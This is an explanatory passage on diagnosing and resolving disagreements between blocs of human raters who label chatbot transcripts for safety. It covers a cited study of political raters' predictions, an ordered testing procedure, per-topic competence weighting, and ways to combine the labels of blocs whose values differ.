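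Predictions about a particular group can be more useful for identifying a cause. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, asked Americans which YouTube comments would offend people with other political affiliations. This table compares agreement between the predictions and the target group's own labels (XRR) with agreement inside the target group (IRR):

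| Target group | Who predicted | Agreement with target group | Agreement within target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Independents | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.127 | 0.139 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.145 | 0.208 |

Independents agreed with Democrats and Republicans about as well as members of those parties agreed among themselves. The independents seem to have understood what offended each party. All the agreement figures are low, though, and none of those for predictions differed significantly from what random groups would produce.

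In the values story, each invented bloc should be able to predict the other's labels, because everyone knows what the transcripts mean. In the misreading story, D, E and F would wrongly expect everyone to flag professional advice. In the pharmacist story, A, B and C couldn't tell which doses the pharmacists (D, E and F) would flag, but the pharmacists might well predict that A, B and C would pass them. Stereotypes can spoil this test, because a rater who thinks "pharmacists flag everything about medicine" will predict many flags correctly without understanding any of them. The transcripts therefore need to include some safe doses.

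### An ordered procedure

The order of the tests matters because some of them change what raters know. Raters have to make predictions before they read one another's explanations, for example. Clarifying the rules should come before supplying facts, because someone who thinks doses are outside the task has no reason to flag a dose on learning that it is dangerous. A workable order is:

1. Have raters relabel some disputed transcripts after a few weeks and predict the other bloc's labels. Stop if the split doesn't recur.
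2. Ask each rater to restate the rules, use gold items that test only the rules, and try clearer wording on a random half of each bloc. If it works, give it to everyone.
3. Test the relevant knowledge with gold items, then give everyone the same facts and have them relabel privately.
4. Have raters explain any labels that still differ and judge both sides' explanations. Discussion can follow.
5. Check the result on new transcripts.

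The three stories would produce these results:

| Test | Values | Misread rule | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Same split | Same split | Same split |
| Predictions | Both blocs mostly right | D, E and F expect everyone to flag doses | A, B and C can't tell which doses D, E and F will flag |
| Clearer rule | Same split | D, E and F flag insults and pass doses | Same split |
| Dose limits and slang glossary | Same split | No split left | Everyone flags both |
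| Explanations | Both blocs keep their labels | No split left | No split left |

All three stories start from the same table, but their final labels differ a great deal. A majority flags transcripts 1 to 6 in the misreading story and 1 to 9 in the pharmacist story. In the values story, a strict majority still flags only 1 to 3, and transcripts 4, 7, 8 and 9 remain tied.

It would be risky to conclude that the blocs have different values just because tests for other explanations have all failed. A, B and C might distrust the dose sheet or still misunderstand the rule. Positive evidence would make the case stronger, such as accurate predictions, explanations that name the same competing concerns on new transcripts, or labels that change when a flag has different consequences.

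### What to do with a bloc

If the blocs differ in expertise, the project should weight raters by their competence on each topic. A single weight per rater wouldn't help with the invented table. If transcripts 1 to 9 are unsafe, A and D are each right on nine of the twelve, and B, C, E and F are each right on seven, so the blocs have equal total weight and transcripts 4, 7, 8 and 9 stay tied. With separate weights for each topic, the pharmacists would decide about doses and the other three raters about slang.

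Those weights should come from gold items or other outside evidence, because weighting by agreement can penalise a minority. Pandita and colleagues tried a quality filter that scores raters by how well they agree with others. It removed 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents from one dataset, and eight or nine raters from each group in another. Agreement among Republicans in the first dataset then rose from 0.185 to 0.307, so the removed Republicans had disagreed with other Republicans as well. Some may have been careless, but the filter can't distinguish carelessness from an unusual view.

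If the cause is an error, the project should correct the instructions and have the affected raters relabel, rather than just reverse their disputed labels. The new round should include a sample of items on which everyone agreed, because D, E and F may also have given the expected label on other transcripts for the wrong reason. For raters who turn out to have no real opinion, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding their responses or giving them less weight.

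If the blocs have different values, the project should keep their labels separate and decide openly how to combine them. In the invented example, the majority of A, B and C flag transcripts 1 to 6, while the majority of D, E and F flag 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. Requiring both blocs to agree would flag three transcripts, and accepting a flag from either would flag nine. A project could instead weight each bloc by its share of the chatbot's users, or use group-aware reward training. It can use statistics to compare the consequences of each rule, but somebody has to choose one and should record why. Chew and colleagues say that evaluation should match the choice, so a system trained on several standards shouldn't be scored against a single label.

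### Mixed cases

Real blocs will often have more than one cause. A, B and C gave nine "safe" labels to the three transcripts about doses. Suppose two labels change after the raters get a clearer rule, four more change after they see the dose limits, and three don't change. The project can accept the six corrected labels and treat the other three as a possible difference in values.

Even then, the count of four may overstate the effect of the facts. A rater who had misread the rule and didn't know the dose limits might change a label only after both corrections, and the procedure would attribute the change to whichever came second. With enough raters, a project can randomly assign them to four groups that get the clearer rule, the facts, both or neither. If labels change only in the group that gets both, neither correction is enough alone.

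Expertise and values can also go together. Pharmacists who have seen overdoses may know more about the danger and be less willing to tolerate it. The project can then ask separately how likely a dose is to hurt someone and how much risk a chatbot should be allowed to take. The pharmacists' answers should get extra weight on the first question, but their knowledge of medicines doesn't entitle them to extra weight on the second.
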